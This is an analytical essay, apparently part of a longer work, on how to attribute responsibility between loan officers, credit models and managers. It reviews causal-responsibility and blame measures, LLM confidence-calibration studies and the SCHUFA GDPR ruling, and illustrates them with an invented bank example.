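Counting mistakes by path is a poor way to assign responsibility because it ignores what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) assigns responsibility for a bad outcome based on whether it was avoidable and whether the AI flagged the case by requesting a human decision. The outcome is "inevitable" if a human deciding alone would also have produced it, and "avoidable" if not.

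| | AI flagged the case | AI did not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | The human who decided | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin count an AI's failure to flag a case against it even when a human would also have got the case wrong. This may seem odd, since asking would have changed nothing, but they argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether a human could help. The AI's share of the responsibility has to pass to the bank or the developer in any event.

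Blaming the human for every flagged mistake that was inevitable is harder to accept. Suppose an applicant's credit record wrongly includes a stranger's default, and nothing in the file reveals the error. An officer working alone would also have refused the applicant, and under the rule the officer is responsible. But the officer could not have discovered the error, and so does not meet Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral blame. The officer can still be asked to explain the wrong decision, but may have a good explanation.

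Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also measure how blameworthy a whole system is. They calculate how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with humans alone, then reduce the blame for any savings. By this measure, the invented bank is blameless at either threshold, because its reviewer alone would have made 200 mistakes.

They tried the framework on two cases. In the first, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays, and the final grade was the sum of the two scores, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights. Agreement with the true grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and they reported the remaining 0.522 as the degree of blameworthiness. But their own definition calls for comparing the system with human graders, not with perfect agreement.

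The other case was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weak neural network made the confident diagnoses and passed uncertain ones to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The system's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the "doctor" alone. The system made 73 avoidable mistakes and 85 inevitable ones. It had flagged only two of the inevitable ones, so the "doctor" answered for two of the 158 mistakes. This result is plausible for that system because the weak network was badly overconfident, but we can learn little from it about real doctors.

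The stand-in doctor diagnosed flagged X-rays without using the weak network's output, so the experiment could not produce a case in which the AI misled the reviewer.

The first loan could be such a case. Under an 85 percent threshold, the file goes to the officer, who would have lent but refuses after seeing the model's forecast. If the applicant would have repaid, a human alone would have got this right, so the outcome is avoidable. The rule therefore holds the AI and the designer of the flagging responsible and assigns no responsibility to the officer. But the justification for blaming them was that flagging the case could have prevented the mistake, and the AI did flag it.

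A better way to assign responsibility is to look at what changed the officer's mind. Whoever chose to show the forecast before the officer had reached a view should answer for that choice. The officer should also answer for the decision if they had the time, information and authority to check the applicant's income but dropped a well-founded opinion because of a number. An officer who had two minutes for the file and no access to the bank statements is much less responsible.

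It is hard in practice to establish what the officer would have done alone. After a bad refusal, an officer has an incentive to claim that they would have approved the loan. The only good evidence is an estimate that the officer recorded before seeing the model's forecast.

### When stated confidence is wrong

Pools and thresholds both depend on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgment is right. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, and require the stated probability to equal the actual frequency within each group. If 80 percent of applicants repay their loans, a model that gives everyone an 80 percent chance is perfectly calibrated for applicants as a whole but useless for choosing between them. A more useful model might be calibrated overall but underestimate how often self-employed applicants repay.

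Miscalibration can reverse a decision. Suppose the model in the example overstates its log-odds by a factor of two, so that its evidence justifies a forecast of 0.33 instead of 0.2. With equal weights, combining 0.33 with the officer's 0.7 gives more than 0.5 under either pool, so the bank should have lent. Tammet and colleagues show that dividing the overconfident party's weight in the log-odds pool by the factor of overstatement corrects the problem exactly. However, the bank has to know that factor, and they assume in their experiments that it does.

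Language models are often overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88 percent, while 79 percent of the answers were right. The models were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the actual chance of success was 9.6 percent. This is a problem for handoffs, because inflated confidence can put the model above the threshold on the hard cases that most need a human.

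Later models vary a great deal. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 difficult multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, came last with 0.367, so a bank that updates its model cannot assume that its old threshold still works.

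On some tasks, a model's stated confidence may not indicate whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six leading models on one narrow task, identifying an author's age. For five of the models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right, or were less likely. Some models were also consistently more confident than others. If a bank weighted such models by their stated confidence, it would give the most influence to whichever model habitually produced the highest numbers.

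*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models internally encode a well-calibrated signal of their own accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal made the stated figure much more reliable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that users of commercial models often have no access to the models' internals, so a bank may depend on the developer to make this adjustment.

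A conventional credit model is easier to check because it produces a probability for every applicant. The bank can compare those probabilities with repayments, but only for applicants who received a loan.

### Shared mistakes and double counting

Even well-calibrated parties gain little from each other if they make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three human raters were right on 62.5 percent of items and an AI on 65.3 percent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78 to 79 percent, so humans and AI could correct many of each other's mistakes. Yet routing each item to one or the other added little to the better party's accuracy, because the routing methods were poor at choosing between their answers.

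How much human and AI mistakes overlap depends on the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and AI models at spotting AI-generated legal evidence. Accuracy on the same images correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, but at 0.66 to 0.84 between models. A bank that pools two AI models may therefore gain less than one that pools a model with an officer. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors tended to go in the same direction, and that prompting the AI to disagree or to use different information did not reliably help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested predictions about new ventures, combining the best human with the best model did no better than the model alone.

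The stranger's default on the credit record would cause this kind of error, because the officer and the model would both lower their forecasts and the pool would count one clerical error as two pieces of evidence. Adjusting the weights may not fully fix this. Tammet and colleagues find that when two forecasts share half their evidence, no common weight removes all the error, because the right correction differs from case to case.

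Double counting also occurs when the officer sees the model's forecast first. Suppose the officer's independent estimate would have been 0.85. The linear pool, with equal weights, would combine this with the model's 0.2 to give 0.525, and the bank would lend. But after seeing the 0.2, the officer becomes cautious and enters 0.7, which leads to the refusal at 0.45. The model has influenced the decision twice, once through the officer and once through the formula. Its effective weight is about 62 percent, although the bank's policy sets it at 50.

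*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the damage when a person treats overlapping evidence as independent. The expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ/T²

where τ is the precision of the AI's signal, T is the total precision of the AI's signal, the human's signal and what was known beforehand, and λ measures the overlap. Say the prior knowledge has a precision of 1 and each signal a precision of 2. The error is then 0.20 with no overlap and 0.36 with complete overlap. The human alone would have had an error of 0.33. So with complete overlap the person would have done better without the AI.

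The bank can largely prevent this kind of double counting by having the officer enter an estimate before the model's forecast appears.

### Who answers for each number

The weights in a pool are not shares of responsibility. In the example, the officer had half the weight but favoured the loan. If the refusal was a mistake, the officer was right, and it makes no sense to ask them to defend half of it.

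The officer answers for whether the 0.7 was a careful and honest estimate. Averaging the two forecasts gives the officer a reason to exaggerate. An officer who believes 0.7 but wants the loan approved can enter 0.81, which lifts the equally weighted average just above the cutoff. The bank can discourage this by tracking officers' Brier scores, since an honest forecast gives the best expected score. Tracking works against exaggerated optimism but not exaggerated pessimism, because the bank can follow the loans it makes but can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

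The model's figure of 0.2 has no author who can be questioned. The developer should answer for any claims it made about calibration, and the bank should answer for whether it checked those claims on its own applicants. If the developer tested the model on salaried employees and the bank uses it on freelancers, the bank has more to answer for.

The managers who set the weights are responsible for them and for the resulting refusal, even though both forecasts were made in good faith. They should be able to show each party's past accuracy, explain why they chose one formula over the other, and say whether the officer saw the model's forecast first. They are still responsible if software learned the weights from data, since somebody chose the data and decided to use the result. Managers should also know how often the officer's forecast could change the outcome. If it almost never could, they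 should stop describing the decision as shared, whatever the legal tests for an influential score may require.

Whoever sets a handoff threshold answers for the mistakes they accepted in advance. In the invented example, a threshold of 90 percent leaves about 30 wrong decisions that no human looks at. That may be reasonable, but the executive who chose the threshold should be able to explain why before an applicant complains. The executive also answers for the reviewer's workload and should explain why the threshold sends 400 files to review. The reviewer should explain the judgment made in each file.

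The employee who sends the letter has the smallest part. They did not make the decision and cannot be expected to defend it, but they should stop an obvious error, such as an officer's forecast entered as 0.07 instead of 0.7.

### Whether confidence shifts answerability

Suppose the model recommends a refusal with 55 percent confidence, and the officer who receives the file refuses. The officer arguably now owns the decision, because the low figure was a warning. Foreseeability is one of the conditions for blame, and an officer who knows that the model is little better than a coin toss on this file can foresee that copying it may be a mistake. The officer therefore needs a reason to refuse other than the model's recommendation.

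But a low-confidence warning shifts answerability only if the officer learns something about the file from it. They learn nothing if the model gives 55 percent on nearly every file. Developers and banks also have a motive to produce such warnings, because a developer that lowers its model's stated confidence, or a bank that raises its threshold, can make reviewers answerable for mistakes without preventing any. So low confidence can make the officer answerable for how they judged the file, provided they had the means to judge it, but the bank remains answerable for sending them the file under those conditions.

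Suppose the model recommends a refusal with 95 percent confidence and the officer follows it. If the bank has checked that such recommendations are right 95 percent of the time, and nothing in the file suggests that this one is wrong, the officer acted reasonably, even though about one in twenty of these refusals will be wrong. The figure doesn't excuse the officer if they knew something relevant that was missing from the model's data, such as a signed contract for a better job that the applicant mentioned in the interview. The 95 percent applies to applicants with similar data, and the officer knew that this one differed from them in a way the data didn't show.

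Under a handoff, the officer might never get to mention the contract, because the case stays on the automated path when the model is confident. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this is a basic limit of the method. To hand over the right cases, the system has to identify where the human is better, and it cannot do this when the human relies on information that it cannot observe. But the bank knows that its officers interview applicants, so it has to justify letting the model refuse people without asking the officer who met them, however confident the model was.

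An officer may also have relied on a 95 percent confidence figure that was wrong. If the bank trained its officers to trust the figure and never tested it, the officer has a good excuse that the bank lacks. If the bank had circulated results showing that recommendations with 95 percent confidence were right only 80 percent of the time, the officer should have taken that into account, and the bank should explain why it kept displaying the figure.

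## Measuring how much each party contributed

The weights in a formula don't reliably show influence, because a loan officer can hold half the weight and almost never change a result. So researchers have tried to directly measure causal share, the degree to which one party's judgment or action determined the outcome. Some measures cover a whole year of decisions and others cover a single refusal, and the same officer can score 0 on one measure and 1 on another.

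### What the model's output leaves open

Douer and Meyer call their measure ResQu, short for Responsibility Quantification. Imagine someone who sees the model's recommendation on every file but not what the officer does with it. If this person can always predict the bank's decision, the officer has added nothing. The harder the decision is to predict, the larger the officer's share:

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

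Z is the decision and Y is the model's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision in which one answer has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(Z), the uncertainty about the decision, equals 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the model's output.

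Suppose the model recommends refusal on half of all files, and the officer follows 90 percent of its recommendations, whether they are to refuse or approve. Half of all applicants are still refused, so the entropy of the decision, H(Z), is 1. For someone who knows the recommendation, the decision has an entropy of only 0.47, so the officer's share is 0.47. If the officer follows 99 percent of recommendations, the share drops to 0.08.

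The other 0.53 in the first case covers everything that the recommendation predicts, including files on which the officer would have reached the same answer without help, so it is not the model's contribution alone. If an officer and a model both spot the same missed payments, they will agree for that reason, but the officer gets no credit for spotting them.

The share is also an average over all applications. If a handoff sends the officer 15 percent of applications and half of all applications end in refusal, the officer's share can't exceed about 0.15, even if the officer has complete control over the applications they receive.

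Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an autonomous weapon. Its software classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to fire. One object in five is a target. Each party's ability to tell targets from other objects is its detection sensitivity, measured as the gap between the average readings for the two groups, in standard deviations. When the software's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at more than triple it is close to zero. If both are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent. It rises to 60 to 80 percent if both are equally poor, because poor software gives the operator little reason to rely on it.

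These figures are for a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate the software is, shares its designers' priorities and sees different evidence from the software. Loan officers often read the same records as the model, so their share would probably be lower. If the software is three times as sensitive as the operator, but the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, the operator's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. A bank might see a similar rise if it tuned its model to avoid defaults above almost all else and its officers cared more about approving good applicants.

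The calculation also leaves out time. A system that waits for the operator's approval gets the same score as one that fires unless the operator stops it. That seems wrong when the operator has two seconds to react.

### Computed, measured and felt shares

Real people are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the formula's predictions with what students did. Each student played a quality inspector who decided whether a rectangle came from a batch of long, "defective" items or short, "intact" ones. A red or green signal showed a classification system's output. The experimenters made the two batches overlap more for some of the 60 students, so those students were less able to tell them apart. Every student worked with both a weak and a strong system. Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution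 from 1 to 7.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far off for weak students with a strong system. They overrated their own ability and relied on the system too little. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the system's signal. Part of their large share was therefore influence that made the decisions worse. In a second experiment, 30 more weak students had a measured share of 43 percent with the same system, so the first result was probably not due to chance.

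Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, though a correlation can be that high even when one prediction is 34 points too low. Measured and felt shares had a correlation of 0.94. The students' ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much the students had contributed.

"Felt responsibility" is also too strong a term for what the students reported. The questions behind it asked how much they had used the system and whether they could have managed without it. Another question asked whether a human using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students' answers to that question averaged 4.3 for the strong system, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the students may well have thought that someone could contribute little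 and still be responsible.

### Good and bad officers with the same score

ResQu measures how much less predictable the officer makes the decision, and an officer can be unpredictable for bad reasons. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, and both its recommendations and the officer's overrides are split evenly between approving and refusing loans.

| What the officer does | Overrides | Officer's share | Expected mistakes |
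|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and corrects all 20 mistakes | 20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Overrides one file in ten at random | 100 | 0.47 | 116 |
| Tosses a coin for every file | about 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 1,000 | 0 | 980 |
| Checks every file and always agrees | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Never opens a file | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The best officer has a share of 0.14, and the coin-tosser has a perfect score. An officer who reverses everything scores zero because the decision can always be predicted from the recommendation. The last two officers are the most troubling. One did the job and found nothing to change, perhaps because the 20 mistakes left no trace in the files, while the other did no work. No calculation based only on recommendations and decisions can tell them apart.

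Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a defensible case of zero human contribution in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator starts an automatic wash. If the sensor is faulty and the tank is full, the detergent ruins the milk. This happens about once a month across 30 tanks, so an alert is correct 99.975 percent of the time.

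Operators often remember when they last filled a tank, and they estimated that they could judge its state correctly nine times out of ten. But even when an operator believes the tank is full, an alert that it is empty is right 99.8 percent of the time. Climbing up to check costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty, while washing a full tank costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for obeying the alert. A sensible operator always obeys, so the operator's share is zero.

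That zero depends on which options the researchers included. In their calculation, the operator can either start the wash or climb the tank. In one scenario they gave the factory's staff, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert and was away from the control room when it came. Calling the supervisor would have cost much less than 750 shekels. If operators could usually reach the supervisor, the best policy might be to call whenever they had doubts, and their share would no longer be zero.

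### Measuring a single decision

An average over a year of files is little help to an applicant asking about one refusal, and entropy can't be calculated for a single decision because it has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, keep the original formula for repeated use and add two measures for single events.

One method measures the human's share of the information by comparing three forecasts: one from the system's information alone, one from the human's alone, and one that combines both correctly.

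share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, human)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for completely incompatible ones. The human's share is large when the combined forecast is far from the system's and close to the human's.

In the first loan case, the officer's 0.90 and the model's 0.40 correctly combine to 0.86 if half of all applicants repay and the evidence is independent. The distances from this combined forecast are 0.413 to the model's forecast and 0.056 to the officer's, so the officer supplied 88 percent of the information. But if 90 percent of all applicants repay, the correct combination is the model's own 0.40, and the officer's share is zero even though the officer did the same work.

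This measure shows what the officer's information should have contributed, assuming the officer combined it perfectly with the model's. It does not show what the officer actually did, so an officer who ignored the bank statements and copied the model would get the same 88 percent.

The other measure partly fills that gap by scoring how reasonable the chosen action was:

reasonableness = e^(U − U*)

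Here U is the expected payoff of the action the human chose, given all the available information, and U* is the expected payoff of the best action. The best choice scores 1, and worse choices score less.

Douer and Meyer describe a case where a system detects a signal and a human rejects it. The chance that the signal is real is 72 percent given the system's information alone, 1 percent given the human's alone and 8 percent given both. The human supplied 79 percent of the information, and rejecting the signal was fully reasonable. The signal turned out to be real, as it will in 8 percent of such cases. A bank that judged its officers only by results would punish an officer who made a good decision like this one.

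This score depends on the units in which the analyst states the payoffs. In Douer and Meyer's borderline case, the worse action has a reasonableness of 78 percent, which corresponds to a payoff difference of about 0.24. If the same payoffs were stated in units a hundredth of the size, such as cents instead of euros, the difference would be 24 and the reasonableness almost zero. The score can identify the best action, but a figure such as 78 percent has no meaning until someone justifies the choice of units.

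Douer and Meyer suggest applying these measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. UBS had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends on how many earlier warnings had been false, and on what staff could have found out for themselves. An inquiry could get both from the bank's records, and they seem more useful than the fact that this warning was right.

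### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

Entropy plays no part in the measure that Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose. They give each party that helped to cause an outcome a degree of responsibility of

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the party's own action to become decisive. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote was already decisive, so each winning voter scores 1. If the result was 11 to 0, five other people would have had to switch before one vote could matter, and each voter scores 1/6.

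Suppose the bank lends only if both the officer and the model approve.

| Officer | Model | Result | Officer's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approves | Refuses | Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Approves | Approves | Loan | 1 | 1 |

When both refuse, either refusal would have been enough to block the loan. The officer's refusal would decide the outcome only if the model had approved, so N is 1 and the officer's score is 1/2. When both approve, either one could have stopped the loan by refusing, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2. Because the scores aren't shares of a total, the bank can't tell the officer that half the mistake belongs to the model if the borrower defaults.

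The score can depend on how an analyst describes the case. In the first loan, the bank averaged the officer's forecast of 0.90 and the model's forecast of 0.40, and refused because the average was below the required 0.80. If the analyst records only that the officer favoured lending and the model did not, the officer scores 0 for the refusal. If the analyst records the forecasts themselves, the officer scores 1/2, despite having argued against the refusal, because one change would make the officer's forecast decisive. Had the model's forecast been 0.65, the bank would still have refused with the officer's forecast at 0.90, for an average of 0.775, but would have lent with it at 1.00, for an average of 0.825.

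Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of cause that takes into account what is normal, and this could be used to exclude forecasts of certainty as too unusual. It would help the officer only if the analyst treated every forecast above 0.90 as abnormal, which is hard to defend for a bank with many safe borrowers. Researchers in this field generally accept that such scores depend on the model of the case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls its own score, from the same family, "model-relative".

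Chockler and Halpern acknowledge other limits, and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. In one of their examples, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They score both people at 1/2, although by their own formula each should score 1, since the porch would have survived without either load. Either way the scores are equal, though most people would probably hold the first person more responsible.

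Their separate measure, blame, is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

A doctor who unknowingly prescribes a fatal drug may have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect because it was well documented, which would raise the blame. The same argument would arise over an officer who didn't notice that an applicant's credit record included a stranger's default. Blame can be calculated from what the officer believed or from what they should have believed, but most of the dispute is over what they should have known, which someone has to decide.

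### Dividing blame among people who could have cooperated

Individual scores can be tiny even when a group is plainly at fault. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen sharing a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and correctly reasons that holding back would change nothing. Loan officers who accept an impossible quota may be in the same position, since one complaint would achieve little even if forty together might succeed.

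Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame first. They consider how much its members could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been costly. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

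For two parties, such as an officer and a manager, the officer's part is

½ × [v(officer) + v(both) − v(manager)]

where v is how far each could have lowered the chance of a wrongful refusal. Suppose the officer alone could have lowered it by 0.2 by phoning the applicant, and the manager alone by 0.4 by correcting a data feed. Together they could have lowered it by 0.9, because the corrected data would have told the officer what to ask. Ignoring costs, the officer's blame is ½ × (0.2 + 0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35, and the manager's is 0.55. Unlike the scores of Chockler and Halpern, these add up to the total of 0.9.

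The Shapley value has a strong mathematical argument in its favour, because it is the only method that meets three conditions set by Friedenberg and Halpern. The individual amounts must add up to the group's blame, they must stay the same if the parties merely swap names, and a party's amount must never fall when its contribution to every possible group rises.

The cost adjustment makes the results more realistic but also more open to dispute. In another example, a committee of seven rejects a good bill. A member for whom switching her vote would have cost 2,000 units has a blame of 0.073, while one with the same beliefs and a cost of 500 has 0.120. A member who voted for the bill still has 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others. An officer who would have lost a bonus by overriding the model would similarly get less blame than one who risked nothing, but somebody would have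 to assign a cost to the lost bonus and to the officer's fear of losing it.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to those who contribute more to the task. An officer who does most of the work on a file controls most of what could have gone differently, and so can receive more of the blame. It would be odd to thank someone for taking on difficult cases and then blame them because only they could have got those cases right.

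The objection is weaker against Friedenberg and Halpern's method than against one that simply divides up the result, because they count what a party could still have done to prevent the harm. Hard work therefore does not by itself attract blame. But a capable officer has more unused power to prevent mistakes than an incompetent one, so their method blames the capable officer more. Some of that extra blame is fair, because a person who could easily have helped has more to explain.

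*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows a flaw in the Shapley value that is harder to excuse, which is that a party can receive more blame after improving its performance. In an invented example, an officer can use or ignore a model's evidence, which is currently poor because a manager has neglected the data.

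| | Correct decisions now | Correct decisions if the manager fixes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Officer uses the model's evidence | 60% | 95% |
| Officer ignores it | 70% | 70% |

The officer who uses the evidence gets 5 points of blame, and the manager gets 30. If the officer starts ignoring the evidence, accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent, but the officer's blame rises to 12.5 points and the manager's falls to 12.5. The officer's blame rises because ignoring the evidence would waste the improved data if the manager ever supplied it. The manager never did, so the formula penalised the officer for making the better choice with the data available.

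Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids this, but it leaves some of the blame unassigned. They also want to ensure that nobody gets more blame merely because the investigator does not fully know how they behaved. For example, a bank that failed to log what its officers saw on screen should not be able to fill the gap with assumptions that count against the officers.

It may also be a mistake to insist that the amounts add up. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper's comparison with a stew, in which the flavour comes from the combination and no ingredient has its own percentage. A bad refusal can be like this when it takes a wrong credit record, a rushed officer and a badly placed forecast on the screen to cause it. The Shapley value still assigns each party a number, but it comes from the rule for dividing and may not correspond to anything that happened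 in the bank.

### Why a share does not settle accountability

The officer who checked every file and the officer who opened none both had a share of zero. The bank should treat them very differently, because only the first performed a duty. To tell them apart, it needs to know what the job required and whether each officer did it, and the formula includes neither.

People with equal shares can also differ in blame because of what they knew. Two officers might each make the decisive refusal, one after relying on a record that looked sound and the other after noticing that the name on it belonged to someone else. Both score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's main measure. Their measure of blame would distinguish the two, but only after an investigator had established what each officer knew.

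ResQu's largest omission is the power to change the arrangement. The formula treats the weights, the workload and the override rules as given. Suppose a bank starts requiring a written justification for every override, and officers go from following 90 percent of recommendations to following 99 percent. Their share falls from 0.47 to 0.08. It would be fair to expect less explanation from them, but for a regulator's purposes the missing 0.39 does not pass to the model. The managers who wrote the rule should answer for it, although the equation has no term for them.

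An analyst can include the managers in the other measures by treating the weights as a variable. In the first loan case, raising the officer's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would have led to a loan, so the managers who set it would score 1. But the analyst has to choose to include the weights, and one working for the bank might well leave them out.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) takes a different approach to power. Its metric, for people and machines moving through a shared space, is based on how far one party's action reduces the options open to another. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the metric to groups. Nobody seems to have adapted it to lending, but it would suit software that lets a loan officer refuse an application freely but requires a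 manager's signature to approve one.

The 2025 paper calls causal responsibility a possible prerequisite for liability, blame and moral responsibility. "Possible" is right because, although a person who had no effect on an outcome usually has little to answer for, there are exceptions. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and an officer who never opens a file has neglected a duty even if every decision was correct.

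### The case for measuring anyway

Without a measurement, people tend to assign responsibility by job title. At the cheese factory, the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief all held the operator fully responsible for the ruined milk, although the calculation showed that obeying the alert was the best policy. Given the calculation's result of zero, the managers have to say what the operator should have done instead, though the result does not prove that the operator was blameless. Douer and Meyer hope that such figures will protect workers from becoming moral crumple zones.

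The measures can also test an employer's claims. A bank may say that its officers make the loan decisions and point to the button each officer uses to make them. If the officers' share over a year of records is 0.03, they had almost no effect on the decisions. The bank could have discovered this before launch by comparing the model's accuracy with its officers' on old loans. Rough figures would have been enough, because Douer and Meyer's results depend mostly on which party is better and by how much.

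This argument holds despite most of the counterexamples above. A high share is weak evidence of good oversight, since tossing a coin would also produce one. A share near zero is more informative because it has few explanations: the officers may be copying the model, they may be checking its work and finding nothing to correct, or the rules may prevent them from acting on what they find.

Officers may contribute little to decisions because the model is good or because they let its errors stand. The bank can find out which by slipping some files with known errors into their normal workload, and by asking officers who spot an error but don't correct it why they left it. If officers catch and correct the errors, the bank can defend their low share as the natural result of a good model. If they don't, the bank should stop telling applicants that a person decided.

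## When the law treats an influential AI score as the decision

Some laws give people extra rights when software makes a decision about them or has enough influence over a human's decision. A bank may then have to give an applicant an explanation or a human review, and an employer may need to have its software audited. Lawmakers and judges disagree about how much influence is enough, and the duties don't always fall on the organisation that accepted or rejected the applicant.

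### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. The company groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts repayment from how those others behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her its data and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its methods and gave her the score, which was 85.96 percent according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions. OQ could learn very little from the score alone, which would have passed the 80 percent cutoff in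 the loan example.

The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

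The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the Court held that even calculating a repayment probability could qualify. The score easily met the condition about automation because SCHUFA's software produced it. Since the Court applied that condition to the score rather than to the bank's decision on the loan, it did not matter for this purpose whether someone at the bank read the file afterwards.

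The bank's behaviour mattered to the condition about significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on a score, and had found that when the score is too low, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that such a score plays a determining role and significantly affects the applicant. It did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough.

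The Court also rejected the view that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because that would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but an applicant could not use that right against SCHUFA if SCHUFA had made no decision. The bank might owe the information but generally could not provide it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

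SCHUFA therefore answers for its own automated decision when lenders rely on its scores this heavily, even though the bank makes the loan. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The person must also be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They seriously doubted that it did, and if it did not, SCHUFA was breaching the prohibition.

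### What "draws strongly" covers

The finding about refusals concerns low scores only. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, which refuses 196 of the 200 with low scores. Its officers read the other 800 files and refuse half. By Douer and Meyer's entropy measure, the officers' share of all these decisions is 0.85, because an adequate score does not predict the outcome. But the score almost entirely determines the outcome for the 200 people with low scores, who are also the most likely to want an explanation. The Court was right to look at them separately, since the overall average would have hidden how much the score affected them.

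The same reasoning could apply to the first loan under the equal-weight formula, because any model forecast below 0.60 leads to a refusal whatever the officer thinks.

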